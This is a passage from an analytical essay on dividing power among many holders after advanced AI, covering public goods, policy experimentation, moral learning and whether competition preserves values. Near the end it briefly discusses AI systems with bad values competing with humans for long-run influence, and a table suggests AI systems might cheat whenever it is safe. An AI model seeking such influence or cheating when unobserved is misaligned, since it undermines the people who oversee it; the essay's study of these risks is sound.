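With a million owners, the deal makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards, but with fewer than a thousand it isn't worth making. Forethought guesses that people might value a shared good anywhere from as much as a private one to a million times less, with each factor of ten in between equally likely. If so, a thousand owners could make a worthwhile deal in half the cases, and a million could in all of them.

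But each owner would prefer to leave the funding to the others. If 999,999 owners fund the shared good and one keeps her galaxy for herself, she gets 999.999 units from their galaxies and 1 from her own, slightly more than the 1,000 she would get by joining in. Every owner faces the same temptation, and if they all give in, each gets only 1 unit. Secure borders don't prevent this, so a million owners who never interfere with one another could still miss out on nearly everything they might have had.

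People could fund a shared good through a contract that takes effect only if enough of them sign it. If the contract needs every signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it, but if it needs only 90 per cent, people may refuse to sign and hope that enough others will. Forethought calculated what would happen if 100 million people each had to pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to each of them. In the equilibrium it studied, where everyone signs with the same probability, the contract had a 0.001 per cent chance of taking effect. The chance rose to 99 per cent if people valued the good a hundred times more.

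Advanced technology might make contracts easier to enforce, but it could also create new ways to avoid paying for shared goods. Forethought suggests that people might alter their own minds to stop caring about a shared good, so that nobody would expect them to contribute. It hasn't ruled out a voluntary scheme, especially one with several rounds in which people could see who had paid before. For now, it favours one or a few governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for.

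A more speculative idea is that people might fund shared goods without contracts or taxes. A vast universe may contain many minds that reason as we do, and some philosophers think a person should treat her own choice as evidence of what those minds will choose. On this view, if she funds a shared good, she can expect many of them to do the same. Even a dictator might then fund it, so shared goods would no longer be much of a reason to divide power. But this requires people to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and to believe that their decisions are linked to those of minds they will never meet.

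### What a common fund would need

A tax is compatible with settled shares if its terms are part of the division. Each owner could keep 70 per cent of what her galaxy produces and pay the rest into a common fund, and no neighbour could increase its share by force. But people may compete for control of the fund. If a bare majority can spend the money on its own projects, it can use politics to take from the minority. Requiring broad agreement for each project would limit this, although some worthwhile projects would then fail to win approval.

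Broad agreement doesn't guarantee good results either. Forethought gives the examples of a society that agrees to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave empty huge regions of space that could have been full of happy people. People might also prefer to cooperate within smaller groups. Suppose a nationalist values a good for his own nation a hundred times as much as one for everybody. He would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide, because the larger group is only ten times as big.

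Dividing power without a common fund can also leave less for shared goods than a single ruler would. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and everyone wants one unit for personal comfort before spending anything on the shared good. A single ruler would keep one unit and spend 999 on the shared good. If 900 people divided the resources equally, they would spend 900 units on comfort and only 100 on the shared good. With a common fund, they would spend more than 100 only if they valued the shared good enough to give up some comfort. In the cases Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading out resources sometimes did. If people always devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared goods, as they roughly seem to today, neither coordination nor spreading out resources changes the total.

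### When no holder has the right values

All these benefits depend on what the holders care about. Some people who write about AI risk worry that values are fragile, meaning that slightly different values could lead to completely different worlds if people or machines pursued them with enormous power. *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason to take this seriously. Two people might agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant, or what kinds of brain should have them. Both would support better hospitals today, but if each had a galaxy, they might build things that the other considered worthless.

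Multipolar value fragility is the claim that this problem remains when many holders share power and none of them has the right values. If ten holders fill ten galaxies with ten kinds of ornament, someone who cares about happy lives is no better off than if a single holder filled them all with one kind. Adding holders helps only if at least one of the new ones has the right values, or values close enough to be worth something. In Forethought's first model, a division with no bodhisattvas scores zero, however many holders it has.

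That model also treats values as completely fragile by counting a rival's galaxies as worthless. If they were worth half as much as a bodhisattva's, the score with 10,000 holders would rise from 43 to about 65 per cent. The case for dividing power would also change, because a single ruler with slightly wrong values would no longer be a total loss. Including the right values matters more when values are more fragile, because other values are then less able to make up for their absence.

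Many people still feel that a world of many powers would be less extreme than a world with one, even if none of those powers had quite the right values. If the ten owners lived side by side, they might trade, argue and copy one another, and a mixed society could develop that none of them had planned. Dividing them into distant, isolated galaxies would prevent much of this contact, but neighbours with secure borders could still have it. It is less clear why the mixture would be good and not just moderate. To show that it would be good, someone would have to explain how the owners could learn from one another about values that none of them had at the start.

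## Do discovery and moral learning need rivals?

Competition is the usual explanation for how people discover things. Different groups try different things, and those that don't copy the better ideas fall behind. If this is true of values as well as technologies, a division of power that ended rivalry might also end learning, and whatever each owner believed at the time of the division could last as long as the galaxy.

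But "competition" here covers several steps. People have to try different things, somebody has to compare the results, and others have to copy what worked. In some versions, people also move to wherever life is better, or whoever does badly loses resources. Protecting shares from force doesn't prevent most of these steps, so it matters which of them discovery and moral learning depend on.

### Mill, Hayek and Nozick on experiment

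In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for "experiments of living". He thought that people are too fallible to know in advance which ways of life are best, so anyone who wants to test one should be free to do so. A few original people would discover better practices, and the rest could follow them. This argument depends on variety and voluntary copying. An eccentric needs protection from neighbours who want to stop her experiment, and a secure home and income help to provide it, but she doesn't need the chance to take her neighbours' property.

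Mill used the same idea to explain why Europe had kept improving. Its nations and classes had followed many different paths, and each wanted to force the others onto its own. Their attempts rarely succeeded for long, so the variety survived, and in time each group accepted something good from the others.

Societies that try out different values are hard to compare. Two towns that try different treatments for cholera can count the deaths, but if one society devotes itself to contemplation and another to adventure, each may look like a failure by the other's standards. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed comparing pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. A similar test for societies would need people who had lived in both, so the societies would have to be close enough for people to move between them.

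The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for competition in markets. Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture, starts from the premise that competition is useful only when nobody knows the result beforehand. Holding an exam or awarding a poetry prize would be absurd if we already knew who would do best. In a market, people use prices as a guide to where to look. If copper becomes expensive, some people will search for more of it and others will look for ways to do without it, without needing to know why the price rose. Witt's *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) separates two claims in this tradition. One is that markets use knowledge scattered across society, and the other is that competition to innovate creates new knowledge.

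Hayek insisted that some people must lose through no fault of their own, because adjusting to new circumstances changes both relative and absolute incomes. Electric light, for example, can ruin even a good candle maker. A partition would therefore get in the way of discovery if it guaranteed everyone's relative wealth, but not if it guaranteed only the boundaries of their property. The candle maker would then keep the workshop, even though it was worth less.

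Settled shares might still weaken one part of Hayek's process. In his account, competition shows people how to improve and also forces them to imitate the improvement if their income depends on the market. He called this pressure "a kind of impersonal coercion". An owner who could live entirely off her own galaxy could ignore her neighbours' discoveries. That would be a serious loss if one of them was a cure for a disease that was killing people in her galaxy. The loss is less clear for values, since the values that earn the most income may not be the best ones.

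Seizure plays no useful part in Hayek's argument. He thought experimenters needed private property and the rule of law to protect them from majorities who would rather not change. He also admitted that nobody can test the theory in the cases that matter most, because nobody knows what competition failed to find. The only evidence is that societies which rely on competition have discovered more than others, and that comparison is too broad to show which step was responsible.

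In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes a framework in which people may found any kind of community, join any that will accept them, and leave when they like. Because nobody knows enough to design the best society, he relies on a filtering process in which many communities start, people leave the ones they dislike, and those that can't keep their members have to change or close.

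If 90 of a commune's 100 members leave, the other ten may be unable to run the farm and may decide to sell it. The commune has then failed, although nobody used force to take anything from it. Nozick's framework forbids such force. He distinguishes three kinds of utopians: those who would impose their ideal on everyone, those who would only try to persuade everyone, and those who just want their ideal to exist somewhere. His framework rules out the first kind but lets the other two pursue their aims.

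This filter works only on communities that need members. A galaxy owner whose machines did all the work could lose every resident and keep the galaxy. Outsiders could still infer something about life there from the departures, and so learn from the failure even if it never ended.

The economist Charles Tiebout had already applied similar reasoning to local government in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). In his model, households reveal what they want by moving to the town whose taxes and services suit them. Tiebout assumed that people know about every town, can move freely and don't depend on a local job, and that no town's policies affect its neighbours. Boadway and Tremblay (2010), in *Reassessment of the Tiebout Model*, keep some of his insights but find the model far from compelling as either a description of federal systems or a guide to designing them.

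Competition to attract outsiders can encourage new ideas. Donahue's *Dynamics of Diffusion* describes Boryeong, a small Korean town with no major industry but plenty of mud. A mayor elected in 1994 set out to make use of the mud, and the town now holds a famous mud festival. Other resorts may have lost visitors as a result, but they lost no land. The same kind of competition can also discourage good ideas. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), labour and environmental rules may spread more slowly if lawmakers worry that businesses will move to another state. Lawmakers who avoid a rule for this reason might never find out whether it works.

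### Was Europe inventive because its states fought?

Historians still debate a version of Mill's explanation of Europe. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that the Roman Empire contributed most to modern growth by collapsing and never being restored. No later ruler united most of Europe, while successive dynasties reunited China. Kings within European states also had to share power with nobles, the church and self-governing cities. Scheidel thinks the resulting competition, including war, encouraged stronger states, overseas expansion and eventually industry.

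Joel Mokyr puts more weight on ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Between about 1500 and 1700, scholars across Europe wrote to one another, read the same books and competed for patrons and fame in a network they called the Republic of Letters. No ruler controlled the whole continent, so none could silence a thinker everywhere. Descartes, a Frenchman, did much of his work in the Dutch Republic. After the Inquisition forbade Galileo to publish, a firm in Leiden printed his last great book. Mokyr believes that Europe needed both political division, which gave thinkers somewhere to go, and a common culture, which gave them a larger audience than any one state could.

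Galileo needed a printer whom the Inquisition couldn't reach, not a Dutch state capable of conquering Tuscany. The presses in Leiden could have kept running even if a treaty had permanently fixed every border in Europe. Scholars would also have kept competing for fame, since a scientist who loses a race to publish still has a laboratory to work in.

War may have helped in less direct ways. Rulers who feared their neighbours had a reason to employ engineers and mathematicians, while secure rulers might not have bothered. The Dutch Republic was a refuge partly because it had fought Spain for its independence. Military technology sometimes had peaceful uses. In 1774 John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and his boring methods soon produced the accurate cylinders that James Watt's steam engines needed.

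Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) makes the strongest case that fighting produced knowledge. He describes early modern Europe as a tournament in which rulers spent heavily on war to win glory and territory, and learned from each campaign how to make better guns and ships. These discoveries do seem to have needed rivals, but much of what the rulers learned was how to fight, which would be worth less to people whose borders were already secure.

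The evidence from other places is mixed. India had many warring states as the Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century, and no industrial revolution followed. Under the Song dynasty, one government ruled most of the Chinese population, and China was still among the most inventive societies of its time. But the Song also had powerful enemies to the north. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), attributes much of Britain's later lead over the richest parts of China to convenient coal and to land in the Americas. If he is right, political fragmentation explains less of that lead.

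An earlier period of Chinese history shows the danger of relying on contested shares. For more than two centuries before 221 BC, rival states fought one another while philosophers travelled from court to court offering advice. The fighting may have made rulers more eager for that advice, and the period was one of the great ages of Chinese thought. But the fighting ended with the state of Qin conquering all the others, which left only one court. Later histories report that Qin's ruler ordered the burning of books.

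European rivalry did great harm even though no one won it outright. The Thirty Years' War alone killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. Historians can't rerun the continent's history with secure borders to see how much science and industry would have appeared anyway. Mokyr's mechanisms seem able to work without war, while Scheidel gives war a larger role, and one continent's history isn't enough to establish how much larger.

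### How American states copy one another

The American states come closer to settled shares than early modern Europe did. None of them can annex another, and a federal government has authority over them all. In a famous defence of this arrangement, the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that one courageous state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

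Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, examined whether states learn from such experiments. He studied changes between 1998 and 2001 in the Children's Health Insurance Program, in which states design their own insurance schemes for children from poor families. He analyzed the states in pairs. In the Ohio–Oregon pair, for example, Ohio is the possible copier and Oregon the possible model, and a second pair reverses the roles. Fifty states make 2,450 such pairs each year.

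Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, explain how Volden recorded copying. He compared six components of each state's programme, including eligibility, benefits and whether families had to pay part of the cost of treatment. If Ohio introduced a feature that Oregon had the year before, he counted the pair as a possible case of copying. Possible copying occurred in 10.4 per cent of the observations. He also classified each state's programme as successful or not, and estimated which characteristics of the two states made copying more likely.

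Volden reports strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs and for changes made by legislatures instead of administrative agencies. States also tended to copy others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours. No state had to lose territory for this to happen, and states kept their own policies when others copied them.

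*Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) shows that this method can make coincidence look like copying. If every state would eventually adopt a rule for its own reasons, the late adopters would seem to be copying the early ones, even if they had never heard of them. This can severely exaggerate the amount of copying, so Boehmke proposes leaving out pairs of states that have nothing left to copy from each other. Gilardi and Füglister consider the problem much less worrying in Volden's study, because the health programmes had several components and weren't all moving in one direction.

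States can learn from failure too. A later study by Volden followed welfare-to-work policies across the 50 states from 1997 to 2002. It found that only states with highly professional legislatures abandoned policies that had failed elsewhere, according to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*. The states that had tried the failed policies survived as those policies disappeared. This is an advantage over learning by conquest, which tends to destroy a society's good ideas along with its bad ones.

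Not all copying involves learning. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, mentions a Californian trade law of 1931 that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typing errors. Politicians may also look for policies that win elections. Gilardi (2010) studied cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries and found that signs of a cut's electoral success affected whether other governments imitated it. Fixed borders make it safe to learn from others' experiments, but they don't ensure that anyone will learn the right thing.

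### Who will go first?

If states can freely copy a successful policy, each has a reason to wait for another to test it first, which is the opposite of what Brandeis predicted. Rose-Ackerman (1980) raised an early version of this objection in *Risk Taking and Reelection*. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, credit her with showing that governments acting separately can free-ride on one another and waste effort by duplicating experiments.

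A simplified version of Cai and Treisman's model shows how large the loss can be. Suppose 50 similar states can each test a new policy at a cost of 3. Each test has an independent, even chance of success. If at least one succeeds, every state can adopt the successful policy and gain 10.

| Number of states that run a test | Chance that at least one test succeeds | Total gain to all states, minus the cost of the tests | Net gain to the last state that decides to run a test |
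|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 247 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 369 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 94% | 457 | −2.4 |
| 7 | 99% | 475 | −2.9 |
| 15 | almost 100% | 455 | −3.0 |

The country does best with seven tests. But once one state has decided to run a test, a second state would spend 3 to raise its own expected gain by only 2.5, so it waits. Adding more states makes this worse, because the country would benefit from more tests while each state's incentive to run one stays the same.

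The states in this example are all alike and have many equally good policies to test. Strumpf finds that states which differ more have less reason to wait, because a neighbour's result tells them less about what would work at home. He also finds that a choice of several policies can encourage experiments, since a state learns more by testing something new than by repeating its neighbour's test. Cai and Treisman are less hopeful, and expect that if one policy looks more promising than the others, every state that runs a test will choose it.

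Rivalry can overcome the temptation to wait, because a state that expects to gain territory or customers by being first has a private reason to pay for the test. But it also has a reason to keep the result secret, or to discover something that others can't use. Andrews (2015), in an article about research by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, explains that competing states may deliberately choose policies that are unattractive to similar states nearby. So rivalry may increase the number of experiments but reduce what everyone learns from them.

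Competition between politicians may also encourage policy innovation. *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations* (2005) models state politicians who want federal office and try new policies to show voters how able they are. As a result, there may be more innovation than under a central government. Strumpf cautions that this result depends heavily on how one models the election, and that ambition can also make politicians more timid.

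*The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* (Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, 2019) counted welfare experiments in each US state between 1978 and 2007, including both new rules and requests for exemptions from federal ones. Among governors who could run again, those who had won their last election by a larger margin experimented less. Each standard deviation increase in the margin (9.4 percentage points) was associated with about a tenth of a standard deviation fewer experiments. This might suggest that politicians need the threat of losing to make them experiment.

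Governors who couldn't run again because of term limits experimented more than those who could, and the competitiveness of a state's elections made no significant difference. Bernecker and colleagues explain both patterns by what a governor has to lose. A popular governor seeking another term risks a good reputation if an experiment fails, while one about to leave office risks much less. The effects are modest, and governors with safe majorities may differ from others in ways the statistics don't capture. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people experiment most when their positions are most at stake.

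A central government can also organise experiments without competition between regions, so variety in policy doesn't require many independent powers. Cai and Treisman cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in the previous five years, including payments to keep teenagers in school in 15 areas and anti-smoking programmes in 26. China ran local experiments under Mao and his successors, and the Soviet leadership extended successful regional experiments to other areas. Wiseman and Owen describe how US federal agencies designed and largely ran rigorous experiments in fields such as farming and education.

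There are two reasons not to leave all experiments to the centre. First, in Cai and Treisman's model, national politicians need to win only a majority of districts, so they are tempted to try very risky policies on districts whose votes they can do without. Secure local rights would let those districts refuse. Second, the centre may become less open to new ideas. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that large institutions drift from their purpose and stifle innovation, and gives the example of the committees that approve research on human subjects. One example is not a systematic comparison, but the worry is fair for a centre that answers to nobody.

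Prizes and pooled funding could encourage experiments without changing shares. In the example with 50 states, a common fund could reimburse seven tests for a total of 21, or 0.42 from each state. Each state would then expect to gain about 9.5. Without the fund, the state that ran the only test would expect to gain 2 and the others 5 each. The fund could instead pay a prize of 6 to each state whose test succeeded. The average cost would be the same, but the states would bear the risk of failure. A single prize for the best result would bring back some of the waste of a contest, though only the prize would be at stake.

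As with moral public goods, each state would prefer the others to pay, so contributions to the fund would have to be part of the original division. Callander and Harstad propose a different reward. As Andrews describes it, the federal government would run a kind of tournament in which the state with the best results keeps its policy and the others must adopt it. This gives states a reason to develop policies that would work elsewhere. But it puts each state's right to govern itself at risk, so it fits poorly with settled shares unless the holders have agreed in advance which policies the tournament can cover.

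Prizes work best when people know what they are looking for. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a large reward for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea, and anyone could test a method by sailing with it. Nobody can write the terms of a similar prize for discovering something valuable that no one yet values. That kind of discovery requires people to recognise a good argument or a good life when they come across it, which brings back the problem of comparison.

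### Learning from equals who disagree

Power holders might also improve their values by arguing with one another instead of listening to yes-men. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from increasing the number of holders from one to somewhere between 10 and 100. After that, each extra critic is less likely to raise a new objection.

The holders of power have to differ from one another as well as be numerous. Forethought suggests that two groups with different outlooks, such as an AI company's leaders and a country's government, could do better than one, even if each group were uniform internally and the two had seized power together.

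Rivalry isn't part of this mechanism and could easily interfere with it. If Anna could gain territory by persuading Ben to disarm, Ben would have good reason to distrust her arguments for pacifism, however sound they were. If neither could take anything from the other, he could judge her arguments on their merits. Secure shares also protect critics. A courtier who contradicts a king may lose his position, but a neighbour with her own secure land can say what she thinks. Rivals do have the advantage of being highly motivated to find each other's mistakes, but scholars who compete for reputation have much the same motive without threatening anyone's property.

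Having more holders could also help because someone with unusual values might develop the best case for them and persuade the others that they had overlooked something important. Forethought calls such people champions. For example, most holders might care mainly about conscious experience, while one recognised a completely different kind of good. People without power could make the same case, but they might lack the advanced AI needed to work it out, and powerful people might not take them seriously.

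Forethought thinks that champions would be unnecessary if at least one holder were a "superreflector", someone who would have AI systems build the strongest case for every known set of values and invent millions of new sets. It guesses that between one person in 10 and one in 10,000 would do this. At the higher rate, ten holders have about a 65 per cent chance of including a superreflector. At the lower rate, 100 holders have only a 1 per cent chance, and it takes 10,000 to reach 63 per cent. Having more than 10,000 holders would therefore add little in this way.

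Mill would have had doubts about leaving the opposing side of an argument to a machine. He thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will defend them in earnest. But he also wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, its supporters should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments they can. A machine that could make sincere-sounding cases for a million value systems would go far beyond anything Mill imagined, but its owner could silence it more easily than an equal, by turning it off when the argument became uncomfortable.

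All these numbers are guesses, and no experiment has measured how the values of very powerful people change when they argue with one another. The mechanism also depends on the holders talking to one another. Forethought warns that they might instead talk only to admiring friends and flattering AI systems, in which case a hundred holders would reflect no better than one. Secure shares make this easier, because a holder who has nothing to fear from her neighbours can safely ignore them.

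Distance would make it even easier, and settlers of far-off galaxies might lose contact altogether. To learn from each other, they would have to do so before they left, or keep some of their resources uncommitted until they had heard from the others.

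## Does competition improve values or wear them away?

Values can spread without anyone changing their mind. If a warlike tribe drives a peaceful one out of a valley, the valley becomes more warlike, although nobody in either tribe has learned anything. The same thing happens more slowly if people with one set of values have more children or make more money than their neighbours.

Some writers think this kind of selection produced the values we most admire, and that those values will decay without it. If so, a partition that protected every holder from its rivals could do lasting harm. Others expect selection to strip away whatever doesn't help people compete, including most of what makes life worth living. In that case, a partition might be one of the few ways to protect those things.

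### How competition could have made people kind

The hopeful argument starts with where human values came from. Our ancestors lived under Malthusian conditions, in which populations grew until food ran short, so small advantages decided whose descendants survived. This harsh competition produced creatures who love their friends and write music, which is hard to explain if competition destroys everything except the urge to reproduce.

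Competition doesn't usually leave a single winner, either. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in water that varies little for miles, yet they include a huge number of species. A cell that puts more energy into armour has less for growth, so no design is best at everything. A species that becomes very common also becomes a better target for parasites and predators, which helps its rarer competitors. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Similarly, in politics, a king who looks likely to conquer a continent gives all the other kings a reason to join forces against him.

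Cooperation is also a good way to compete, because people who hunt and fight together can beat people who don't. But each member of a group is tempted to take the benefits and leave the work to others. On this account, many of our feelings evolved to deal with that temptation. Affection keeps useful partnerships going, anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone becoming strong enough to ignore the rest. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideas that parents could teach, such as duty and justice.

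A simple game shows when cooperating is the better choice. Two partners each get 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose your partner cooperates until you cheat once, and then cheats for ever. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, cooperating is worth 30 points to you on average and cheating only 14. If the chance is 20 per cent, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. With these scores, cheating is better whenever the chance of another round is below one half.

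Competition should therefore produce recognisably human values only under certain conditions, and a society of advanced AI systems might not meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What might change with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can unite against a member who abuses them | One system might be stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from working together | Nobody cooperates if one side's gain is always the other's loss | Systems with single, opposed goals might have little to trade |
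| A real but limited risk of betrayal | Trust and fairness help people deal with possible cheats | Systems that could read one another's minds might not need trust |
| Repeated dealings and good memories | A cheat loses future partners | Long-lived systems with full records might do better than people |
| Good communication | Partners have to agree on a plan | Systems might exchange thoughts directly |
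| Limited powers of calculation | People follow rules such as "don't steal" because they can't work out every case | A system that could work out every case might steal whenever it was safe |

Some of these changes would increase cooperation but remove the reason for having a conscience. If machines could always identify exactly when cheating would benefit them, they might almost never cheat and still have nothing we would call honesty.

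*The Selfish Machine* gives a darker account of natural selection, in which selfishness is the normal result and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives. Even when altruism does evolve, it may not extend beyond the group. Caleiro, in a Berkeley dissertation on whether altruism can scale up, observes that many theories explain cooperation within groups by conflict between them. Such conflict would explain loyalty to one's own group better than concern for strangers. It is also easier to explain why powerful people are decent to those who could unite against them than why anyone should be kind to pigs, which cannot join a coalition.

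We are also judging competition by values that it gave us. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, interviewed for ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, imagines a small fish that gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which could give rise to a big fish that would eat it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still have good reason to stop the process before it produces the big fish.

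Most of the conditions in the table don't require anyone to have the power to seize anything. Neighbours with secure borders can deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated and refuse to trade with them. So even if the hopeful argument is right, much of it supports contact between equals rather than rivalry. The exception is its claim that, in the past, groups that cooperated badly tended to disappear and be replaced by groups that cooperated better.

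### Cultures that no longer die out

The economist Robin Hanson, whose model of a space race appeared earlier, thinks humanity is already suffering from too little of this replacement. *Our Big Oops* compares culture to a car on a winding road. The steering is variety and selection among cultures, and the bends are changes in the environment and random changes in the culture itself. The car can stay on the road if the bends are gentle and the steering is quick, but not if the road gets worse while the steering gets slower.

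According to Hanson, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly and had little contact with one another. War, famine and disease put them under constant pressure, and neighbours quickly replaced any culture that stopped working well. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single worldwide elite culture has absorbed much of what made the nations distinctive. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, activists keep changing social norms, and cultures rarely die. Hanson concludes that our norms are drifting in ways that make societies less able to sustain themselves.

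Hanson doesn't think this applies to everything. A firm can try a new production method by itself, and if the method fails, the firm may go bankrupt without harming its country. It is much harder for one person to change what everyone expects about marriage or schooling. He compares these shared norms to the features that define a biological species. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's outline of one of his talks, gives the premise behind the comparison, which is that competition between species or whole cultures matters more for adaptation than competition within them.

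Falling birth rates are his main evidence. If they continue to fall, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who double in number about every 20 years, would then inherit the world within a few centuries, and might later drift in the same way. He lists possible remedies but finds none of them attractive. They include dividing the world into isolated cultures, which would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease.

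Birth rates have fallen, but that doesn't show that weak selection between cultures is the cause. Couples might have fewer children because children have become more expensive or contraception more reliable. Drift is also hard to tell from progress. Hanson suggests that rich societies may be returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and democracy and less war and domination. Many people would call those changes improvements, even if they made a society grow more slowly.

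Hanson answers that a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else either. This is a good reason to care about surviving, but not to want as many descendants as possible. How much a lineage must grow to survive depends on its neighbours. A nation that could lose its land to a larger one may need to keep up with it, while the owner of a secure galaxy needs only enough people or machines to keep things running.

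Secure ownership creates a different problem. When a peasant culture failed, its neighbours took over the fields. But if a culture failed in a galaxy that nobody else was allowed to enter, the galaxy might stay empty for ever. The terms of a division could pass abandoned shares to somebody else, although the holders would have to agree on what counts as abandonment.

### What competition might remove

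In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is one of his examples. Early farmers often had worse diets than foragers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to outnumber the foragers around them, and farming could spread even if no one preferred it.

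*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares what might happen to people with an experiment from the 1960s. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material, RNA, into a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself. The RNA no longer had to infect a cell, so strands that lost the genes for infection could copy themselves faster. After 74 transfers to fresh tubes, the RNA had lost more than four-fifths of its length. The essay argues that technology will similarly free people from the limits that made many human traits useful, and that anyone who refuses to give up those traits may lose out to people who abandon them.

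Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways competition could wear values away. Both begin with "uploads", people whose brains run as computer programs and who can copy themselves. In the first, an upload rents a module to do arithmetic instead of learning it, then rents others for language and for making decisions. Uploads who keep these abilities for themselves earn less. Eventually, the economy might consist of brilliant modules, none of them conscious. In the second, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull work, because a competitor would get ahead while they spent time on love, jokes or music.

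Today's comfortable societies may be a poor guide to such a future. Economies have been able to grow faster than populations because most people don't try to have as many children as they can, and children take years to grow up. An upload could make an adult copy of itself at once. If the number of uploads doubled every month and the economy doubled every year, average income would fall by a factor of 2,048 within a year. Bostrom expects a population that copied itself freely to end up close to subsistence, with few able to afford a hobby.

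He considers whether art and play might survive as ways to show off. A peacock's tail attracts mates because only a healthy bird can grow and maintain one, and some human accomplishments may have evolved for similar reasons. But uploads needn't reproduce sexually, and an auditor could check their abilities using fewer resources than they would need to display them in a poem. People also show off in ways that have little value in themselves, such as destroying their own wealth in front of a rival.

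Losing this competition could mean extinction or an ever smaller share of the whole. Suppose hobbyists begin with 99 per cent of all wealth and increase it by 1 per cent a year, while workers who never rest increase theirs by 2 per cent. After about 470 years, the groups are equally rich. After 1,000 years, the hobbyists are 21,000 times richer than when they started, but they own only half a per cent of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the hobbyists could have made much better use of the resources the workers claimed.

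Bostrom doubts that property rights would be enough to protect the hobbyists. The workers might steal from them, perhaps by getting governments to pass unfair laws. The hobbyists' own children might choose to work without rest. And the survival of hobbyists would be a moral public good, which each person would be tempted to leave others to support. He suggests taxing the rented modules and subsidising people who keep their minds whole, but he thinks only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could sustain such a policy for long. A smaller power that tried it would become less productive and fall behind its rivals.

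Falling behind is dangerous only if a richer rival can take what the poorer one has, or claim unowned resources first. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that strict property rights might confine the damage to resources the hobbyists never owned. A partition that also covered unclaimed resources would reduce the danger further, and an unproductive galaxy could then stay unproductive. Bostrom might reply that anything able to enforce such a partition would be a singleton, though perhaps a minimal one. Assadi finds it hard to see how anything could stop competitive pressure without a singleton, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

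Bostrom argues only that past progress gives no assurance against either of his futures, and he doesn't predict that either will happen. Nobody knows whether conscious minds would be less efficient than collections of modules.

### Copying the winner's strategy

Someone with good values might avoid losing by copying whatever works. A musician who wants to play in 500 years' time could work without rest until then, just as a competitor who only wants to work would. Paul Christiano made a general version of this idea well known among AI researchers. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a corresponding strategy that would give them similar influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning the humans can later use it for whatever they turn out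 to want.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. If the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow the same strategy herself, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. Competition for the future isn't a symmetrical board game, so the corresponding claim about values remains an assumption.

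*Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) applies the same reasoning to space. It compares the Eudaimonians, a civilisation that wants to fill star systems with happy people, with the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. The post argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as the Locusts because they could also expand at close to top speed. If the two civilisations divided the reachable universe equally and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

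The assumption can fail in several ways. People who refuse to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying, and people who care about suffering can't run a cruel but efficient factory without losing some of what they are competing for. People who value human life have to defend fragile bodies, while a rival made of machines may have nothing so easy to damage. Reflecting on what is right also takes time, and someone who doesn't do it may reach the resources first.

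People may also fail to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it well enough, as Wei Dai points out in a comment on Christiano's essay. An AI assistant that respected its owner's mistaken wishes would then do worse than a rival AI that planned freely. Christiano also worries that people will hand resources to AI systems without checking their values, because it seems like a good idea at the time. He thinks someone who cares less about the distant future might give rivals a single early advantage without changing how the competition works afterwards. Wei Dai replies that even a single loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

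### Rivals who want the race itself

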